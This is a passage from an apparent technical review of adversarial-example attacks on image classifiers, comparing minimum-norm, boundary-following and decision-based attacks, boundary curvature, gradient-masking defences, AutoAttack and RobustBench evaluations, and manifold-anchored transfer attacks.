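$$\text{distance to class } k \approx \frac{z_y(x) - z_k(x)}{\|\nabla z_y(x) - \nabla z_k(x)\|_2}.$$

The class with the second-highest score does not always have the nearest boundary. If a class trails the top score by 1 and the difference between the two scores' gradients has norm 2, its boundary is about 0.5 away. Another class could trail by 2 but have a gradient difference of norm 8, which would put its boundary only about 0.25 away.

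For the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the same reasoning gives a sign step whose size is the score gap divided by the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient difference. On the four-pixel classifier, this size is 0.24, as before. DeepFool calculates the step size from the classifier, whereas FGSM sets it to the budget.

On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.19% of the image's $\ell_2$ norm, against 4.7% for FGSM. This comparison overstates DeepFool's advantage because they gave FGSM one step size for all images, the smallest that fooled 90% of them, so it changed most images more than necessary. The optimisation method of Szegedy and colleagues is a fairer comparison. On one CIFAR-10 network, it found perturbations almost as small as DeepFool's (2.4% of the image norm against 2.3%), but took more than 50 seconds per image instead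 of about one.

### Trading distance against misclassification

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, put the distance and the label into a single objective. For a chosen wrong class $t$, their $\ell_2$ attack minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{k \neq t} z_k(x+\delta) - z_t(x+\delta),\; -\kappa\Big).$$

The first term penalises large perturbations. The second is the targeted form of their capped margin loss, which stops falling once the target class's lead reaches the confidence parameter $\kappa$. The constant $c$ sets how much the perturbation can grow for a given improvement in the scores.

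In the four-pixel classifier with $\kappa = 0$, the value of $c$ determines whether the best perturbation reaches the boundary. At $c = 0.4$, it stops short, with a margin of 0.225 remaining, because going farther would increase the distance term more than it would reduce the second term. From $c = 0.64$ upward, the best perturbation ends at the nearest boundary point.

On a deep network, if $c$ is very large, the first steps greedily reduce the second term and ignore distance, so the attack can end at a boundary point that is farther away than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore use binary search to find a small value of $c$ with which the attack still succeeds. When they compared possible objectives, they tried 20 values of $c$ and ran 10,000 optimisation steps for each.

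Raising $\kappa$ makes the attack continue past the boundary until the wrong class has a clear lead. On the four-pixel classifier, a lead of 0.3 increases the required distance from 0.438 to 0.657. The resulting image is also more likely to transfer to another network. Carlini and Wagner trained two networks on separate halves of MNIST and attacked one of them. The share of attacked images that also fooled the other network rose steadily with $\kappa$ and reached nearly 100% at about $\kappa = 20$.

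They repeated the test with a second network protected by defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's output probabilities, and transfer reached 100% only at $\kappa = 40$. These values are in units of the attacked network's scores, so a $\kappa$ of 20 may be a large lead on one network and a small one on another. With $\kappa = 0$ the image barely crosses the boundary, and a slight further change may restore the original label, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, points out.

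Published comparisons disagree about which attack finds smaller perturbations. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner reported a mean $\ell_2$ distance of 0.17 for their attack and 0.85 for DeepFool. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* used the same network design and found the opposite order, with medians equivalent to about 0.15 for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 0.13 for DeepFool. The difference between a mean and a median is unlikely to explain such a large change in DeepFool's result. Differences in implementation are a more likely cause, because Carlini and Wagner had written their own version of DeepFool, and the later comparison ran Carlini and Wagner's attack at its default settings.

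### Walking back along the boundary

The gradient-based attack of Brendel and colleagues, often called the Brendel–Bethge attack, starts from an image that the classifier already assigns to another class. In their experiments this was the closest such image in the dataset. The attack then proceeds as follows:

1. Search between the starting image and the original, halving the interval up to ten times, to find a point close to the boundary.
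2. Compute the gradient $b$ of the margin at the current point $\tilde{x}$. It is perpendicular to the boundary there, so it gives the boundary's local orientation.
3. Treat the boundary as flat nearby, and find the step $\delta$ that brings the image as close as possible to the original while staying on this flat approximation.
4. Take the step, recompute the gradient and repeat.

In symbols, step 3 solves

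$$\min_{\delta}\ \|x - \tilde{x} - \delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad b \cdot \delta = -m(\tilde{x}), \quad \|\delta\|_2^2 \le r, \quad 0 \le \tilde{x} + \delta \le 1.$$

The first constraint puts the new point on the linearised boundary, which also corrects any drift left by the previous step. The second keeps the step short enough that the linear approximation should hold. The third keeps the pixel values valid.

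In the two-pixel example, the dog image is at (0.6, 0.4) and the boundary is $3a + b = 2$. An attack that starts from a cat image at (0.3, 1.0) and searches along the line between the two images meets the boundary at (0.4, 0.8), a distance of 0.447 from the dog image. With steps of at most 0.2 along the boundary, the attack reduces this distance to 0.251, then 0.076, and finally 0.063 at the nearest boundary point, (0.54, 0.38).

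Brendel and colleagues give two reasons for staying at the boundary. Gradients are more likely to be informative there than around an image the classifier labels with extreme confidence, where they can vanish. The method also needs no constant like Carlini and Wagner's $c$, because it treats the boundary as a constraint instead of a term in the objective.

They tested the attack on six classifiers. For each one they chose an $\ell_\infty$ budget at which the best attack would leave about 50% accuracy. Three of the untargeted results follow. Lower figures mean a stronger attack.

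| Classifier | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under Brendel–Bethge | Median $\ell_2$ distance, Carlini–Wagner | Median $\ell_2$ distance, Brendel–Bethge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 60.1% | 49.1% | 3.24 | 1.15 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 57.1% | 57.0% | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| ImageNet ResNet50, undefended | 51.0% | 37.0% | 0.14 | 0.13 |

The gains are large on MNIST and negligible on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier. The 14-point gain on ResNet50 came at a budget of 0.0006, about a sixth of one brightness level, so saving the result as an ordinary image would round the perturbation away. This gain shows that the attack optimises better than PGD at that scale, but it is little evidence about larger budgets. The comparison also predates Auto-PGD.

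Speed and ease of use are clearer advantages. The $\ell_2$ version came close to its final result after 10 to 20 gradient computations, while Carlini and Wagner's attack often needed several hundred. Raising or lowering the $\ell_2$ version's step limit by a factor of 100 changed its performance by less than 15%, but a tenfold change in the step size of Carlini and Wagner's attack made its results almost 50% worse.

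### Finding the way from labels alone

The Boundary Attack of *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* also moves along the boundary towards the original input, but without gradients. An untargeted attack starts from random noise that the classifier assigns to a wrong class. It then tries a random sideways move that keeps the distance to the original constant. If the label is still wrong, it tries a small move towards the original and keeps the result if that label is wrong too.

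The attack also uses the sideways moves to check how flat the boundary is nearby. Near a flat boundary, about half of them should land on the misclassified side. If far fewer do, the moves are too long for the boundary to count as flat, and the attack shortens them. On CIFAR-10, the Boundary Attack found perturbations about as small as DeepFool's, although it used only the model's predicted labels.

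Its cost is the number of times it must query the classifier, since it learns nothing from a rejected move except that the move failed. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use the failures as well. At a boundary point $x_t$, their attack adds $B$ small random vectors $u_b$ of equal length, records whether each result is misclassified ($\phi = 1$) or not ($\phi = -1$), and averages:

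$$\text{estimated direction} = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x_t + \delta u_b)\, u_b.$$

Here $\delta$ is a small number that sets the size of the test moves. Vectors that point into the misclassified region get a plus sign in the sum and the others get a minus sign, so the average is roughly perpendicular to the boundary. The attack steps in that direction, then searches along the line back to the original for a new, closer boundary point.

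After 1,000 queries on a CIFAR-10 network, the method's median $\ell_2$ distance was 0.56, compared with 2.78 for the Boundary Attack. After 20,000 queries, the figures were 0.13 and 0.27. Chen and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients and suitable step sizes, the method converges to a point where the line from the original meets the boundary at a right angle. The nearest point of a smooth boundary has this property, but more distant points can have it too.

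Newer attacks make more use of the boundary's shape. Suppose an attacker draws a semicircle whose diameter runs from the original image to the current boundary point. Every other point on the arc is closer to the original than the current point is. If the boundary is flat and the semicircle's plane contains the direction perpendicular to the boundary, the arc also passes through the nearest boundary point, because an angle inscribed in a semicircle is a right angle. In the two-pixel example, the semicircle from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.4, 0.8) passes through the nearest boundary point, (0.54, 0.38), so one search along the arc would replace the three steps.

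*CGBA* (2023) searches along such an arc. *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (2025) explains that CGBA chooses the plane using an estimate of the perpendicular direction, whereas the earlier SurFree chooses it at random. The semicircle comes from assuming a flat boundary, but the search can also work on a curved one. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Khine, Li and colleagues, 2026) says that the semicircular search finds a crossing whatever the local curvature, while methods that rely on a flat approximation fail in narrow, sharply curved regions. The paper's own attack runs this search on an autoencoder's compressed representation of an image. An autoencoder is a network trained to compress and reconstruct images.

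The best search may also depend on whether the attack is targeted or untargeted. Reza, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *GSBA^K*, note that the boundary curves differently in the two cases and that CGBA has a separate algorithm for each.

### How flat the boundary is

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, measured the curvature directly. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and two networks, they found the nearest boundary point and calculated how sharply the boundary bends there in each direction along its surface. If $F$ is the difference between the two classes' scores and $H$ is the matrix of its second derivatives, the curvature in direction $v$ is

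$$\kappa(v) = \frac{v^{\top} H v}{\|v\|_2^2\, \|\nabla F\|_2}.$$

(This $\kappa$ is unrelated to Carlini and Wagner's confidence parameter.) The curvature was close to zero in the great majority of directions and substantial in a few. These few directions were largely the same from image to image. When they were estimated from 100 training images, the boundary also curved strongly along them near 1,000 images not used in the estimate.

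*Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016) shows theoretically that the decision boundary's curvature can grow exponentially with the number of layers. According to Fawzi and colleagues, that analysis concerns the largest curvatures in random networks, so it is consistent with a boundary that is flat in most directions.

In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) extend the analysis and point out that a ReLU network's boundary consists of flat pieces. Its curvature is therefore zero or undefined everywhere, and numerical curvature values describe a smooth approximation to the boundary.

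These measurements suggest that an attack starting at the original image can often follow a nearly straight path. DeepFool's small number of steps also suggests this, as does a test by Carlini and Wagner, who moved in a straight line from each of 1,000 original images to its adversarial version. The target class's score rose almost linearly along the way, with a correlation above 0.9. Some attacks may still not take the straight path, because gradients can be unsteady in the region before the boundary even when the boundary is flat.

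An attack that travels along the boundary has less freedom in choosing its steps. If it moves a distance $d$ in a straight line along a tangent direction with curvature $\kappa$, it ends up about $\kappa d^2/2$ from the boundary. It can therefore take long steps where the boundary is flat, but needs short steps and frequent corrections where the boundary bends.

An attack probably has to move in the few directions where the boundary curves most. Fawzi and colleagues took the 200 most curved shared directions, out of 3,072, and measured how much of a perturbation's length lay within them. The share was 60% to 64% for adversarial perturbations, 25% for random noise and about 10% for the difference between two images.

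These measurements also cover only the boundary points nearest to natural images. An attack that starts from noise or a different photograph is far from these points for much of its path. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* reports that the boundary typically becomes flatter as the attack approaches the original image, so the early part of the path is probably the most crooked.

Curvature along the path is harder to compare between studies. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) found that its attack passed through regions of higher estimated curvature than a rival attack did, and reduced the perturbation faster. But it estimated curvature from the second derivatives of the loss without dividing by the gradient's magnitude, so the estimate depends on the scale of the classifier's scores.

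### One budget or many distances

A fixed-budget attack normally yields a success rate at one value of $\epsilon$. A minimum-norm attack yields a distance for every image, which researchers often reduce to a median. The success rate at $\epsilon$ is the share of images whose distance is at most $\epsilon$, which is how Dohmatob and colleagues define their "fooling rate". One run of a minimum-norm attack therefore gives the success rate at every budget, while PGD needs a new run for each.

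The median distance or the success rate at a single budget can mislead on its own. Suppose an attack on one classifier finds distances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.9 and 1.5 for five images, and an attack on another finds 0.28, 0.29, 0.30, 0.31 and 0.32. Both medians are 0.3. At a budget of 0.25 the success rates are 40% and 0%, so the second classifier looks more robust. At a budget of 1 they are 80% and 100%, so the first looks more robust. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by plotting the success rate against the distance as well as giving medians.

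Average distance can also mislead when an attack sometimes fails. Carlini and Wagner tested versions of their objective on the hardest target class for each MNIST image. One version had a mean distance of 2.93 but succeeded on only 18% of the images, while another had a mean of 6.03 and succeeded on all of them. The means counted only successes, so the first version's mean left out the difficult cases.

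These distances are only upper bounds, and a loose bound can also distort comparisons between classifiers. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave a CIFAR-10 network extra training on FGSM images and tracked its robustness with both FGSM and DeepFool. The FGSM estimates exaggerated the effect of the training and did not show an initial loss of robustness that appeared in the DeepFool estimates.

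## The case for judging an attack by whether it crosses the boundary

Fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks search in different ways, but researchers score both by whether the label changes and how large a perturbation that takes. Many people who build and test defences think this is the right way to judge an attack, and that the shape of the path and the look of the perturbation are irrelevant.

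### A claim about every allowed input

Mądry and colleagues start from what the attacker may do. For each image they fix a set $S$ of allowed perturbations, such as everything within an $\ell_\infty$ budget. They then look for classifier weights $\theta$ that keep the loss low even under the worst perturbation in the set:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} J_\theta(x+\delta, y) \Big].$$

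The attacker tries to solve the inner maximization, and adversarial training tries to solve the outer minimization. If the maximum loss over $S$ for an image is below $\log 2$, the prediction stays correct under every perturbation in $S$.

Robustness in this sense is a claim about every point in a region, so one misclassified point refutes it for that image. As long as the point is within the budget, it doesn't matter whether the attacker found it with gradients, by random search or by luck, or whether the path to it was straight or zigzag.

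*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that every defence needs a threat model, a precise statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without one, it may be impossible to disprove the defence's claims by experiment. Attacks must also respect the threat model. If a defence promises robustness only to $\ell_2$ perturbations up to a certain length, a successful $\ell_\infty$ attack outside that limit may be informative, but it does not break the defence.

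They also explain why the worst case matters when nobody is attacking. Suppose a system fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, whereas an attack searches for it directly. If a powerful attacker cannot make the system fail, chance alone probably won't either.

A crossing is also easy to check. Anyone with the original image, the altered image and the classifier can measure the perturbation and read off the label. Nobody has to judge whether the change looks meaningful, and the same budget can apply to every classifier in a comparison. (The test does assume that the true label stays the same, as the usual definitions of an adversarial example do.)

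Carlini and colleagues concede that norm budgets are a poor match for real threats. A classifier that resists small norm-bounded changes may still misclassify a rotated image or an object with a sticker on it. But they think a classifier that fails even the norm-bounded test will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

### Defences that only hid their gradients

The history of failed defences is the main practical support for this view. Many defences relied on gradient masking, which makes a classifier's gradients useless for finding adversarial examples but doesn't remove the examples. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) describes a robust classifier as having its boundary farther from the image, while a masked classifier has a boundary that is just as close but a gradient that points elsewhere.

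Gomes tested several CIFAR-10 classifiers at a budget of 8/255. One, trained on FGSM images at twice that budget, had 77% accuracy under FGSM and 0% under PGD. Another, trained on PGD images, had 35% accuracy under FGSM and 29.5% under PGD. The second classifier is much less accurate under FGSM, the weaker attack, but only it has any real robustness.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masking that followed from their design. Athalye and colleagues found three causes and a way around each:

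- Some defences include a step with no usable derivative, such as a filter that cleans the image. The attacker runs the whole defence forward but replaces this step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. For a filter that barely changes the image, the approximation can simply return its input.
- Others transform the image at random, so any single gradient is unreliable. The attacker averages the gradient over many random transformations.
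- A third group passes the image through a long optimisation loop, which makes gradients vanish or explode. The attacker rewrites the input in terms of another variable, so that the gradient no longer has to pass through the loop.

These techniques broke six of the seven defences completely, reducing their accuracy to between 0% and 9%. They partly broke the seventh, an MNIST defence, reducing its accuracy to 55%. The two defences that did not rely on masking both used adversarial training. The one by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, in line with the original claims.

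By 2020, nearly all papers on new defences included adaptive attacks, which are designed for a specific defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined thirteen such defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them using only known techniques. They broke one defence by removing an exponential and a logarithm that it applied in succession to its outputs. These two operations cancel out mathematically but make the gradients numerically unstable.

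Another of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, kept only the largest outputs in each layer and set the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image could alter which outputs were kept, so the loss jumped between plateaus. PGD seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image. Their attack reduced the defence's published accuracy from 13.1% to 0% with ordinary training, and from 50.0% to 0.16% with adversarial training.

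The path of PGD on this network was extremely irregular, but the irregularity told researchers nothing about whether adversarial examples existed within the budget.

### AutoAttack and the RobustBench rankings

Designing an attack for each defence takes time and skill. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack as a minimum test that anyone could run without adjusting settings. It combines four attacks:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, which accepts any wrong class;
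- Auto-PGD with a targeted version of the difference of logits ratio, which tries the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn;
- FAB, a minimum-norm attack that uses gradients and tries the same number of classes;
- Square Attack, which changes random square patches, keeps the changes that help, and uses no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it, so the combined accuracy can be lower than the accuracy under any single attack. On one CIFAR-10 defence, the best single attack left 31.2% accuracy and the full suite left 29.4%.

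Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published classifiers without randomised components. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one classifier, where the difference was only 0.03 percentage points. The reduction exceeded 10 points for 13 classifiers and 30 points for eight of those. The CIFAR-10 classifier of Mądry and colleagues lost only three points, ending at 44.0%, ahead of several newer defences that had been presented as better.

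*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) turned the procedure into a public ranking. Its standard test is AutoAttack, but it also accepts results from attacks that outsiders adapt to a particular defence. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 CIFAR-10 classifiers in the ranking for an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. In April 2026, the top two entries for CIFAR-10 and for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, were as follows.

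| Test set | Classifier | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Lowest accuracy under any known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet trained with 300 million extra synthetic images | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | The same network with MeanSparse | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet trained with 50 million extra synthetic images | 42.67% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100 | The same network with MeanSparse | 44.78% | 42.25% |

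MeanSparse, an operation that suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal features, appeared to add about two points on each test set. An adapted version of Auto-PGD, which used a smooth approximation to get gradients through the operation, eliminated both gains and left the modified networks slightly less robust than the originals. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a Swin-L, a large transformer network, first on ImageNet.

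The CIFAR-10 figures also measure progress, because the budget and the test are fixed. The best robust accuracy has risen by almost 30 points since the classifier of Mądry and colleagues. A weaker test would make such comparisons less reliable. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports accuracies for ImageNet classifiers from RobustBench under both 100-step PGD and AutoAttack. For eleven of them, accuracy was 2.3 to 6.0 points higher under PGD. This overestimate varied enough between classifiers to reverse the order of one pair, although the two differed by only seven images out of 1,000 under AutoAttack.

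*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack is unrealistic at the standard budget of 8/255, because even simple detectors catch nearly all of its perturbations and few would succeed in practice. This objection is fair for AutoAttack's unmodified output, but an attacker can try to fool the detector as well.

Tramèr and colleagues attacked a defence that flagged an image if adding noise changed its class scores too much. The defence's published detection rate was 71.4%. They noticed that standard attacks produce images that are either unusually close to the boundary or classified with unusually high confidence, and that both kinds are easy to detect. Their attack made an image's class scores match those of an ordinary image from another class and stay stable under noise. The detector caught none of the resulting images.

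### What a failed attack leaves open

Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs to find only one way past a defence, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. A crossing therefore shows that the defence fails on that image, but a failed attack may mean only that the attack was weak. In Croce and Hein's tests, one CIFAR-10 defence had 89.5% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss but 0% with a different loss.

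The reinforcement-trained network of Zou and colleagues is a recent example. Under PGD it had seemed far more robust than the conventionally trained version. Successive gradients along the PGD path had a cosine similarity of about −0.2, meaning that they tended to point in somewhat opposite directions, while the conventional network's figure was about 0.8. Under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, the gap between the networks shrank to 16.7% against 15.4%, and under Square Attack it was 12.0% against 11.6%. (The conventional network did better here than under PGD, so the tests probably used different budgets. But Zou and colleagues also found the large PGD gap at smaller budgets, so a change of budget is unlikely to explain its disappearance.)

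Decision-tree models are an extreme case of the problem. XGBoost, a widely used method, adds up the outputs of many trees. Each tree's output is constant within each of its box-shaped regions of the input space, so the total is flat almost everywhere. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026) attacks an XGBoost classifier that detects phishing web addresses from 48 features, and averages its accuracy over budgets from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations per feature.

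ZOO, an attack that estimates gradients by changing one feature slightly at a time, left average accuracy at 98.0%, almost the same as the classifier's ordinary accuracy of 98.1%. Square Attack reduced it to 36.2%, and HopSkipJump, which uses only labels, reduced it to 65.3%. A small change to one feature rarely moves the input into a different box, so ZOO usually estimates a derivative of zero and then steps in an essentially random direction. In a separate test, going from 20 steps to 200 left the average accuracy unchanged. Rajhans and Khawarev report single runs on at most 300 inputs and did not give the attacks equal numbers of queries, but the 62-point gap between ZOO and Square Attack is too large for sampling error to explain.

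Some attack failures can be detected from the results. Athalye and colleagues advise suspicion if a single-step attack beats an iterative one, if a gradient-free attack beats a gradient-based one, or if an attack with no limit on the perturbation succeeds less than 100% of the time. Gomes found the third sign in a published defence. With no limit, an attacker can turn every image plain grey, which should defeat any classifier, but the defence kept 4% accuracy under PGD. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 73.5% under PGD and 39% under AutoAttack.

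These signs can also come from a badly configured attack on an ordinary classifier. On a small neural network for detecting network intrusions, Rajhans and Khawarev found that PGD was weaker than FGSM. Their PGD took ten steps of 0.01, so it could move a feature by at most 0.1 from its starting value, a third of the largest budget. With steps of 0.05, PGD was stronger than FGSM.

AutoAttack can also fail to find boundary crossings that exist. Against a version of the k-Winners-Take-All defense, it left the model with 18.5% accuracy, while an attack that Tramèr and colleagues adapted to the defense reduced accuracy to almost zero. They conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

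Only a proof can establish robustness. The most robust MNIST classifier in Croce and Hein's comparison had a verified lower bound of 93.32% on its robust accuracy at a budget of 0.3, and AutoAttack gave an upper bound of 93.96%, so the true figure lies between the two. But Carlini and colleagues note that exact verification is often intractable even for modest networks, and that a proof usually covers only a specific set of images.

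### Whether the path reveals robustness

An attack path contains more information than its final label. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) tested whether features of PGD paths can distinguish robust classifiers from weak ones. Durgule used a network with two convolutional layers and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. He trained one version of the network normally and two adversarially, with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2, and measured their accuracy under 20-step PGD.

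| Training | Unaltered images | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

Durgule then recorded one path for each of 3,000 correctly classified images per network. The loss rose similarly on the two adversarially trained networks, and their mean final losses differed by only 0.052. Because the two networks' robust accuracies at budget 0.2 are 60 points apart, Durgule concludes that loss curves do not reliably indicate robustness.

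The evidence for this is weak, because the loss curves come from paths with a budget of 0.1. At that budget the two networks have nearly the same robust accuracy, so one would expect similar curves. Curves recorded at a budget of 0.2 might have differed.

The result for gradient direction is more informative. At the first step, the mean cosine similarity between successive gradients was 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2. The second network, whose gradients were less steady, was slightly more robust at the smaller budget and far more robust at the larger one. So unsteady gradients do not show that a classifier is easy to fool, but they may make PGD less effective, as they did for Zou and colleagues. Durgule did not run AutoAttack, so the 68.24% could be too high.

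Durgule found that steps to failure, the number of PGD steps before the first wrong label, separated the networks best. Most images failed immediately on the normally trained network, while failures on the network trained at 0.1 were spread over many steps. On the network trained at 0.2, many images were still classified correctly after all 20 steps. This measure supports the crossing test because it records when the crossing happens.

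But these paths also had a budget of 0.1, at which the attack fails on roughly 85% and 89% of the correctly classified images for the two adversarially trained networks. The large difference is between those two networks and the normally trained one. The study also used only one small architecture and one dataset, so we can't tell from it how path measurements behave on larger classifiers.

### Would requiring readable perturbations overstate robustness?

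Suppose evaluators counted a crossing only if a person could make sense of the perturbation, as some attacks restricted to natural-looking changes try to ensure. If the budget stays the same, the readable perturbations form a subset $R$ of the allowed set $S$, and

$$\max_{\delta \in R} J(x+\delta, y) \;\le\; \max_{\delta \in S} J(x+\delta, y).$$

Any crossing that exists in $R$ also exists in $S$, so with a perfect search, the restriction can only raise robust accuracy or leave it unchanged. If 60 of 100 correctly classified images have a crossing within the budget, but only 15 have a readable one, the restriction would raise robust accuracy from 40% to 85% without any change to the classifier.

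Because real searches are imperfect, a narrower search sometimes finds more crossings than a broader one. Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD aimed at any wrong class with a version that targeted nine classes one at a time. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted version gave a lower robust accuracy in 35 of 36 comparisons, in one case 35.9% instead of 48.4%. An attack restricted to readable changes might likewise find crossings that an unrestricted attack missed. It would be a useful addition to a suite such as AutoAttack, because every new crossing lowers the combined robust accuracy. Replacing the other attacks with it would lose the crossings that only they had found.

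Whether 85% is an overstatement also depends on the claim made for the defence. If the claim covers every perturbation within the budget, 85% is too high. If it covers only readable changes, 85% is the right figure, and by the rule of Carlini and colleagues an unreadable perturbation does not refute the claim.

The comparison becomes harder if the budget changes as well. Turning a smile into a neutral expression would often require changing some pixels by far more than eight brightness levels, so evaluators who wanted readable changes would probably have to raise the limit. The changes allowed in the new test would then no longer be a subset of those allowed in the original, and a classifier could score higher or lower on the new test.

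## The case that irregular paths make weak attacks and poor explanations

A boundary crossing shows that one classifier fails on one image. Critics of gradient-based attacks also want to know whether the same image would fool a classifier whose weights the attacker has never seen, and whether it would help a person understand why the label changed. They attribute failures of both kinds to the path leaving the region where real images lie.

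### How a path can cross one boundary and miss another

Liu and colleagues attribute poor transfer to drift off the natural-image manifold. They argue that different networks' boundaries partly agree near the manifold but can differ widely farther away.

As a toy example, suppose an image has two values, $a$ and $b$, and every real image has $b = 0$. One network's margin is $a + 3b$ and another's is $a - 3b$. The two agree on every real image, since both put the boundary at $a = 0$. Starting from a real image with $a = 0.5$, a sign-gradient attack on the first network lowers both values and reaches that network's boundary when each has fallen by 0.125. The same change raises the second network's margin from 0.5 to 0.75, making its prediction safer. Moving along the line of real images reaches both boundaries, but requires a change of 0.5, four times as large.

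The attack path in this example is straight but drifts off the manifold. Drift and irregular movement are therefore separate faults, and steadier steps would not necessarily prevent the drift.

Experiments in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) independently confirmed that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold. It is harder to establish whether this is why they transfer poorly.

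### Manifold anchoring

The remedy that Liu and colleagues propose is to pass the current image through an operator $P$, the anchor, before computing the gradient:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}\big(\delta_t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta J(P(x + \delta_t), y))\big).$$

Ideally, $P$ would return an image that is within the budget and close to both the current image and the manifold. In practice, the default anchor shrinks the image to 90% of its size and enlarges it again.

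The anchor changes the gradient, but the attack still updates and returns $x + \delta$ rather than its anchored version, so nothing forces the path to stay near the manifold. Resizing is linear, so we can write it as a matrix $A$, and the chain rule gives the gradient as $A^{\top} \nabla J(A(x+\delta), y)$. The attack therefore evaluates the loss gradient at a slightly blurred image and mixes each pixel's derivative with those of its neighbours.

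The full method also searches for a starting perturbation. Over three rounds, it looks for one that raises the loss on three copies of the source network, each with small random changes to the weights. It then takes ten anchored steps with a budget of 0.03, just under eight brightness levels.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, using ResNet-50 as the source and 12 other networks as targets. PGD's average success rate on the targets rose from 15.2% to 28.6%, and the momentum attack's from 23.4% to 46.4%. These large gains varied with the type of target. For PGD, success rose from 22.2% to 43.4% on six standard convolutional networks, but only from 8.0% to 12.1% on three transformers, which have a different architecture. When the attacker had to produce a particular wrong label, the best average success rate in any of the 16 configurations was 2.8%. If the anchored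 paths were crossing boundaries that all networks share, one would expect higher success rates on transformers and with chosen labels.

### Does the gain come from the manifold?

The two halves of the method help about equally. The anchor alone raised PGD to 20.2%, and the learned start alone raised it to 20.0%. Plain momentum, which does not use a manifold, did better than either.

Liu and colleagues also tried different anchors within the full method. If the drift account is right, attacks should transfer better with anchors that approximate the manifold more closely.

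| Anchor, with the learned start | Average success on 12 targets |
|---|---|
| None | 20.0% |
| Denoising network (DnCNN) | 21.3% |
| Compact diffusion model (OFA-S) | 25.4% |
| Removal of high frequencies | 25.9% |
| Fewer brightness levels | 28.6% |
| Resizing | 28.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 32.7% |
| Tiny-SD, another diffusion model | 33.1% |

As predicted, the two best anchors are diffusion models, which generate realistic images by removing noise step by step. But the compact diffusion model does worse than resizing, and a network trained specifically to remove noise adds barely a point. Rounding the brightness values works as well as resizing, although a rounded photograph is not obviously closer to real photographs than the original.

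Most of the gain could come from smoothing instead. Resizing and frequency filtering suppress fine detail, and rounding removes small differences in brightness. A perturbation that still works after this processing probably depends less on details that only the source network responds to. An older attack that randomly resizes and pads the image reached 31.7% in the same tests without any anchor. However, blurring alone does not explain the whole gain. The translation-invariant attack, which blurs the gradient before taking its sign, reached only 16.7%, though its blur may be a different size.

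Deciding between these explanations would require measuring how far each path strays from the manifold and checking whether that distance predicts transfer. Liu and colleagues instead measure how far an attack shifts the internal features of the source and target networks. Anchoring makes the two shifts correlate more closely, which is evidence of better transfer but provides little evidence about where the path lies.

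### Conflicting signs along an integration path

Earlier work found the problem in a different kind of path. Integrated gradients, a method for explaining a prediction, averages the gradient at points along a line from a baseline, usually a black image, to the current image. It then multiplies each pixel's average by the difference between the two images at that pixel. Some transfer attacks use the result in place of an ordinary gradient because averaging gives a steadier direction. They use the line only to compute each step, not as the attack path.

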